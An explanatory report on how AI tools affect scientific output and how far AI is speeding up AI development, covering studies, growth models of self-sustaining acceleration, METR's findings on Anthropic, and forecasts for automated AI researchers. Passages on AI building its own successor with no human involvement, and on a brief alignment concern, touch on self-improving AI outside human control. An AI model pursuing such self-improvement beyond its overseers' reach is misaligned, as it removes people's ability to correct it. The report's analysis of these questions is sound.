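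The largest study of AI's effect on research output is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. They used a language model to search 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025, in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, for those that applied AI. They found about 311,000, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations.

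AI may not account for all of the threefold difference in output between scientists who use it and those who don't. Hao and colleagues counted scientists as AI users if they had published a paper that used AI, and people who publish more have more chances to do so. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with 3 papers would have about a 2% chance of counting as a user, and one with 30 papers about a 20% chance. AI users would then have more papers on average even if AI had no effect on output. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the difference remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

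Hao and colleagues also found that AI research covers a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other research. They used a model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together, then compared how widely batches of AI papers and other papers were spread. The AI papers clustered more tightly in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the subfields. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite one another, so they didn't build on each other as much.

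The abstract says that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied", which is more than this evidence shows. AI papers can cover a narrower range of topics than other papers without science as a whole becoming narrower. Science would narrow only if AI drew people away from subjects they would otherwise have studied, which is plausible but would need a different test. Some of the clustering might also come from shared vocabulary, because two papers on unrelated subjects look more alike if both abstracts discuss neural networks.

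Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data. This may be why their results differ from those on AlphaFold. Sun and colleagues argue that AI's effect depends on where it improves the chance of success most. They define the gain for a project at distance *z* from existing knowledge as

$$r(z) = \frac{h_{\text{after}}(z)}{h_{\text{before}}(z)}$$

where *h* is the chance of success that a researcher expects with or without the AI. Suppose a tool raises this chance from 50% to 60% for familiar proteins and from 5% to 15% for unfamiliar ones. The gain is 1.2 for the first group and 3 for the second, so some researchers will switch to unfamiliar proteins. A tool that helps most where data is already plentiful would have the opposite effect. Sun and colleagues think AlphaFold belongs to the first type because it learned general rules about how proteins fold.

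Most of the AI methods in Hao and colleagues' data predate ChatGPT. Their early results for language models are consistent with the pattern for older methods, but a general model that can read across fields might behave differently, and a few years of papers aren't enough to tell.

### Predictions, discoveries and benefits

Announcements about AI in science often present predictions as discoveries. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. The result is a very good list of materials to try, and DeepMind estimated that it equalled 800 years of scientific progress. But Kohli, who leads the company's science programme, also says that laboratories still have to make and test the most promising candidates.

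A project on capturing carbon dioxide from the air shows why the testing matters. Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech ran 40 million quantum chemistry simulations to help screen a class of porous materials. Agrawal and colleagues recount how critics then questioned whether the proposed materials would bind carbon dioxide well enough. One of the researchers replied that the team had wanted to try out better techniques, not to identify new materials conclusively. That is a reasonable aim for a research project, but it means the list of candidates is weak evidence of progress in carbon capture.

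The benefits of a tool that works are just as easy to exaggerate. AlphaFold's database contains more than 200 million predicted structures. Determining them all by experiment, at $100,000 each, would cost $20 trillion, but nobody would have paid for most of them. Kohli's claim that AlphaFold has saved many millions of dollars is far more plausible. Since laboratories are still solving about as many structures as before, those savings probably come from solving them more easily, or from work that no longer has to wait for a structure.

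In medicine, the benefit that matters is a treatment that helps patients. R&D World reports that Generate:Biomedicines has taken an AI-designed antibody into Phase 3, the large trials that usually come before approval. A good result would show that AI can help design a useful drug. Finding out whether AI also got the drug to patients sooner would require comparing the drug's timeline with those of similar antibodies designed without AI.

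## Would these tools speed up AI development itself?

AI is already speeding up AI development, at least at Anthropic. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, probably in large part because of AI. General models that write code and run experiments seem to account for most of this, and narrow tools for very little. The best calculation so far suggests the feedback from AI to AI development is not yet strong enough to sustain itself without more chips and researchers.

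### Which tools feed back into AI

A tool speeds up AI development only if AI developers can use what it produces. Even if AlphaFold predicted every protein structure perfectly, the next language model would be no easier to build.

| What the tool improves | What AI developers gain |
|---|---|
| Code for a common operation | more training from the same chips |
| Scheduling in data centres | less wasted computing power |
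| Chip design | more computing power from the next generation of chips |
| Training methods | a better model from the same chips and data |
| Protein structures or chess moves | nothing directly |

AlphaFold might still speed up AI development indirectly, because a company that earns money from a scientific tool can buy more chips, though the same is true of any profitable product.

AI has worked on training methods such as the optimizer, the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its parameters. *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used four language-model agents to design one. One agent proposed hypotheses, another turned them into short programs, a third tested the programs by training language models, and the fourth reviewed the results. The agents wrote in a restricted language, so a compiler could reject invalid designs before any training began. Their optimizer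 beat Muon, a strong existing one, and needed about the same amount of memory.

The results come from the team's own tests, and the new optimizer was used on only part of each network. Li and colleagues also warn that short trial runs can favour designs that turn out to be brittle.

### What AlphaEvolve saved Google

Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own AI infrastructure. Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2025 that one of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rules recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU, Google's AI chip, and sped up FlashAttention, a widely used piece of AI code, by up to 32.5%.

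Another gain was in a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip. AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster, but this cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by only 1%. To see why, suppose the kernel originally took a share *f* of the training time. Running it 1.23 times as fast saves

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.19f$$

A total saving of 0.01 means that *f* was about 0.05, so the kernel took roughly 5% of training time. By Amdahl's law, even a kernel that ran instantly would have shortened training by only about 5%.

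Together, the kernel and the scheduling rule give Google about 1.7% more training from the same chips. That is worth a lot of money to Google but is small compared with the normal pace of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that better software cuts the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, the field gains 1.7% in about six days.

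AlphaEvolve's total contribution is probably larger, since Google may not have published every gain. It also saved engineers time, cutting kernel optimisation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. By May 2026, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing TPUs. They gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, but reported that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

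Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement than Google's. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel already running at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. Gains like these can't keep compounding unless AI also finds new things to improve.

### When would progress sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given capability. With *L* researchers, it improves at the rate

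$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make discoveries only about 1.5 times as fast, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time *A* doubles, the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve falls by about 29%.

Now suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much of it. *A* then takes the place of *L*, and the growth rate becomes

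$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} \propto A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, so if the first takes 12 months, the rest go like this:

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.35, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 11.2 months | 12 months | 13.3 months |
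| Third doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.8 months |
| All of the first ten | 7.5 years | 10 years | 16.7 years |

The last column shows that progress can slow down even when AI does all the research. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, machines that can design better machines won't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, though the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that they "unquestionably" would.

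Passing the threshold doesn't have to bring sudden change either. In the first column, software still takes seven and a half years to become about 1,000 times more efficient. If the formula held forever, the doubling times would get so short that *A* would become infinite after about 15 years, though real software would hit some limit first. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that reaches infinity in this way, and "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up while the numbers of people and chips stay fixed.

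Nobody knows λ and β for AI research with any precision. According to a summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software efficiency and research inputs have each grown roughly threefold a year. If so, λ and β are about equal, and small changes to the other assumptions determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

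### Experiments need chips

One of those assumptions is that AI research needs only thinking. Researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its 2024 research computing on the final training of models it released, and the rest on experiments and other training.

To include this in the model, let research effort *R* depend on both AI's thinking and the computing power *E* available for experiments:

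$$R = A^{a} E^{1-a}$$

If *E* stays fixed, the effective return to AI's work drops from λ to *a*λ. With λ at 0.6 and *a* at 0.58, it becomes 0.35. That moves progress from the first column of the table to the last, so a shortage of chips for experiments could alone stop the acceleration.

This formula assumes that better thinking can partly make up for fewer experiments, for instance by picking more promising ones. If some experiments are indispensable, extra thinking helps less. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well researchers and computing power can replace each other was inconclusive.

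More efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, provided that small experiments are informative, which they may not always be. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that software for the first stage of training improves 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A researcher who tests a new method only on small models could miss much of its benefit.

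The world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable models bring in money for more chips. This feedback could also keep progress accelerating, but it is slower because chips and data centres take time to build.

### How well does AI do AI research?

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

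That is a huge improvement in 11 months, though Anthropic doesn't report what a person could achieve in several weeks. The task suits AI well because it has a fast and reliable scorer. The starting code also evidently has plenty of room for improvement, since a person can make it four times faster in a day.

A test on code that people had already optimised went much less well. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, which comes to about 5,600 hours for the 33-fold gain. METR then gave six AI models the March 2026 version of the code and a budget of up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions.

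Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, expressing a common view that AI picks only the low-hanging fruit. That limit would explain why Claude does so well on Anthropic's test and why AI models struggled to improve NanoGPT. The code that trains a leading AI model is probably more like NanoGPT, because skilled engineers have already spent years on it.

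Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgement. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was given the rest of the session, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. The increase suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but the figures don't show that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when they had made a poor choice.

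In a larger project, Claude agents looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between poor supervision and training on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, which goes well beyond speeding up code.

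### Has development as a whole become faster?

Doing research tasks faster doesn't necessarily speed up a whole company. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that its engineers were merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. But Anthropic also says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

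In a March 2026 survey, the median estimate among 130 of Anthropic's research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. There is good reason to distrust such estimates. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found it weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Controlled trials have found much smaller effects, though with older models. In early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI (METR, 2026). When some of them returned for a later study, they took an estimated 18% less time with AI (uncertainty range: 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited programmers took 4% less time. The true savings may be larger, because the programmers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were often missing from the study. In a separate survey, technical workers said AI tools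 had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast (METR, 2026).

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The index doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Anthropic also said that month that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

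METR reached a different conclusion on 5 November, after spending 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider range for the true acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times.

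Unreleased models may explain much of the disagreement. An Anthropic document on its Haiku 5.5 model put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR says its figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still be read as a steady trend with a single jump at Mythos Preview.

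The acceleration may have causes other than AI's help. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute might have caused Mythos Preview's jump. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But those models appeared in 2024, so they explain earlier progress better than a change that began in late 2025.

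METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, but would have progressed only about 1.2 times as fast without the extra help from AI. Staff using the best internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave those answers very little weight, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

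METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine most of the best evidence because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

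The evidence from OpenAI is less clear. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents useful, but the chart doesn't measure what they discovered.

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks OpenAI's results on real research tasks are roughly flat, and argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process. Help Net Security reported that agents needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. In September, Naam also saw no sign that AI progress as a whole was accelerating, but METR has since published findings on Anthropic's unreleased models that weaken this part of his argument.

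### Is the feedback strong enough?

The simple growth model assumed that software twice as efficient would do twice as much research. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with an estimate. Progress sustains itself if

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times m > 1$$

where *m* is the percentage by which total research effort rises when software becomes 1% more efficient. They take λ/β to be about 1, so everything depends on *m*.

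Cunningham and colleagues estimate *m* using the ECI. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, a threshold they put at about 15% more effort per point.

To see how close AI companies are, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI had made researchers four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain per point would be

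$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

That is 9% per point, well below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The fourfold figure also measures people's output, but people are only one of the inputs to research.

Feedback below the threshold still matters, because it multiplies the progress that comes from adding people and chips. If those additions produce growth *g*, better AI adds *mg*, which improves AI further and adds *m*²*g*, and so on. With λ/β at 1, the total approaches

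$$\frac{g}{1-m}$$

The result depends heavily on how much more productive AI has made research:

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | *m* | Eventual speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 12 times | about 1 | self-sustaining |

Feedback below the threshold could therefore produce a doubling like the one METR found at Anthropic. Self-sustaining feedback would also produce a doubling before growing further, so we can't tell from METR's result which kind we have.

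Naam is more pessimistic. He estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In this table, *m* would then be between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI would have made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Better measurements of productivity could therefore settle much of his disagreement with people who expect an explosion.

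The 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October looks close to the threshold, but they were using a model stronger than Opus 4.8, and a model that has gained more points needs a larger productivity gain to meet the threshold. METR also considered those reports very weak evidence.

Cunningham and colleagues' 9% is an average, and the most recent points may have helped much more than the early ones. The researchers think the feedback is getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft in a METR note (2026). METR later investigated Anthropic and found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times and wasn't confident in the conclusion.

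### Narrow tools or general coding ability?

General coding ability matters much more to AI development than narrow tools do. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* lists the jobs involved in building a model, which include working on theory, writing code, running large computer systems, finding training data and checking that the model is safe. A general model can help with them all, while a narrow tool usually improves one part of one job. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant across their work, and that its fully autonomous contributions are still less important.

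Even AlphaEvolve's faster kernel depended on a generalist model, Gemini, to write the code, though it also needed specialist software to check and time each version.

AI could still speed up the easily checked parts of AI research while the rest lags. By Amdahl's law, if those parts account for half of the computing power needed to train a model, AI can at most double overall training efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

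The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about AI's ability to do AI research. Noahpinion quotes his argument that this research resembles the mathematics AI is now good at, because both reward great persistence in working through easy gains that people have missed. Both may reward persistence, but checking a proof in Lean takes almost no computing power, whereas testing a new training method on a large model can tie up a lot of chips.

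Anthropic similarly argues from its own experience that breakthroughs like the transformer are years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could greatly speed up development without producing any breakthroughs, as long as the company has enough chips to run the experiments.

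## When do forecasters expect AI to run research without people?

Forecasts for AI that runs research without people range from 2027 to around 2050. The early dates are for automating AI research, which mostly happens on computers, while the late ones are for artificial general intelligence, a much broader goal. Few forecasts cover laboratory science, and the experts who have made them disagree widely.

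### What the forecasters mean

*Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, a 2021 post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, gives the broadest definition that concerns research. It defines PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) as AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be a single system or a collection, with some AIs writing papers, some checking them for errors and others managing the rest. Karnofsky thought it might be narrower than AGI and was more likely than not to arrive this century. He didn't say how much faster science would have to go, so people could agree that PASTA had arrived and still disagree about whether much had changed.

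The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses narrower milestones. It is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Its milestones are:

- **Automated coder:** the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
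- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first two milestones compare AI alone with people alone. A company could reach both and still do its best work with people and AI together, so neither date is a forecast of when people would stop taking part in research.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses a definition closer to a closed AI development loop. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) asks when an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. A company with such a system could still choose to keep people in charge of it.

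### The latest forecasts

The AI Futures Project made its forecasts much earlier on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The blogger Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's findings.

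OpenAI has a target rather than a forecast, since it gives no probability of success. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as aiming for a "meaningful, fully automated AI researcher by March of 2028". He also wanted an AI "research intern" by September 2026. That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the intern goal by its own measurements, though people still set the research priorities. In November, The Indian Express reported that the company was still aiming for March 2028.

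Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and others published a paper on the subject in September 2026. According to the magazine Exame, it describes tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that put AGI much later. They come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records of predicting world events. Under the institute's demanding standard, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

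| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI | restated November 2026 | automated AI researcher | target of March 2028 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that could build its successor alone | over 60% by the end of 2028 |
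| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | July 2026 | "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2047 |

The panel's dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist thought 80% likely. The experts' dates therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The panel, Clark and Metaculus made these forecasts before METR's study came out, so some may have changed since.

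Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but Dario Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown, with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If companies do slow down, a missed date won't show that the forecast was wrong.

Several of these forecasters have a stake in the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic both raise money on the promise of more capable AI, and ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into Recursive Superintelligence, where Richard Socher is trying to build AI that improves itself. Another company, Discovery Loop, has backing from Google and plans to use its automated research system on its own AI first. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, wants the industry to pause, and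 an early date makes the case for a pause more urgent. These interests are a good reason to look at how the forecasters got their dates, though they don't make the forecasts wrong.

### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The group's August forecast for an automated coder relied mainly on coding "uplift", or how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of the model tracks uplift minus one and assumes that it keeps doubling at a steady rate. If today's uplift is *u*, an automated coder needs an uplift of *U*, and the doubling time is *d* months, the wait is

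$$t = d \log_2\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 21 months, or about May 2028. The answer depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Wait | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months | spring 2030 |
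| 2 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 months | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value because METR's trial with newly recruited programmers found a similar value. The value of 4 is the average from a survey of Anthropic staff.

The AI Futures Project also extrapolated company revenue and METR's time horizons (the length of task that AI can complete). All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But its members had to guess important inputs for each method, and they acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the inputs had been measured independently.

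The November update extrapolated other trends to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. The trend in research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments, gave July or September 2027. The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can automate gave late 2027, and staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The group also ran its full model many times and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic. The median date in those runs was February 2027.

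The February date deserves the least confidence. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the same model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Throwing out the runs inconsistent with METR fixes the model's starting point, but whatever made it wrong about 2026 could also make it wrong about 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion.

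### How much rests on METR's estimate

Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimates (progress 1.9 times as fast, with AI causing 80% of the increase) to put the speed-up from AI at about

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the 1.9 figure could be from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. With 1.4 in the formula, the speed-up from AI is about 1.3. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so 1.3 would be consistent with his forecast.

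Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that even a doubling of progress is a bigger change than it sounds:

1. Progress comes partly from more computing power for training and partly from better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
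2. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires the square of that in extra work, or four to nine times as much.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten times.

That is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If better AI keeps speeding up the researchers who build it, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive and the tenfold figure very uncertain. The extrapolation also depends on the feedback staying strong as ideas get harder to find, and the growth model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that it might not.

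### Forecasts about science

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also gave a median 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The most optimistic quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and the least optimistic quarter at 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

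The mathematics forecast may already be too cautious. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the prize problems, and in *AI #196* Zvi accepts the proof that a mathematician announced with Claude in November 2026. He reports that Anthropic has since shortened the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If independent mathematicians confirm the proof, AI will have met the panel's condition 14 years early.

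The panel's forecasts for medicine vary even more. The top quarter predicted that drugs discovered by AI will make up 50% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, and the bottom quarter predicted 10%. Even a high share wouldn't mean that AI was running drug research, because people could still be doing all the laboratory work and trials.

The average expert on the panel also predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" progress, a scenario in which AI does years of research in days or weeks, as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. Wladawsky-Berger describes this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. That is a different claim, because an expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the scenario and still think there is no chance that it will happen. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute corrected its own wording after a critic pointed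 out the error.

### Why the dates are so far apart

The forecasts differ partly because they define their targets differently. A superhuman AI researcher has to be good at one field, while the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to be good at every occupation that isn't mainly physical. A forecast of 2027 for the first is therefore compatible with a forecast of 2050 for the second. The forecasters still disagree, though, because Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to AI that can do all white-collar work.

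Much of that disagreement is about whether success on tasks that a program can score carries over to other research. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it carries over poorly. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out much of the messiness of real work. OpenAI has published data on the length of real research tasks that its models complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark would predict.

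Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released anything as detailed, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they examined. But METR's evidence also came largely from tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't refute Naam's main point. Neither does a preliminary result cited by the AI Futures Project, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research taste, because those tasks were also verifiable. Building a Connect Four player from an empty folder is a useful early warning because it is a complete project, but the result can also be scored exactly.

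Reliability matters more when people don't check each result, because errors accumulate. Brendan Halstead, of the AI Futures Project, thinks poor judgement of evidence and poor alignment (failing to pursue what people intended) could hold back the automated coder even if its technical skill keeps improving.

Something like PASTA would require physical experiments as well as the AI research that the forecasts cover, and laboratories give feedback much more slowly than computers. AI research could therefore be automated years before biology, unless better AI quickly leads to better robots and laboratories.

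### How good have the forecasts been?

Experts have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress. Cotra also scores her January forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), and says her prediction for METR's time horizon already looked too conservative by early March. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. Later that year she thought this prediction had clearly failed, but found the evidence more ambiguous when she checked.

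*AI 2027* made the opposite error. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). When it was published in April 2025, the group still considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. The group then became more cautious, but strong results in early 2026 led Kokotajlo to move his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

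In August 2026 the group graded the scenario and found that events were moving at 70–90% of its pace. The scenario correctly predicted that coding automation would define early 2026 and that Chinese models would be about six months behind, but China did not merge its AI projects by mid-2026 as predicted. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, although the group suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this.

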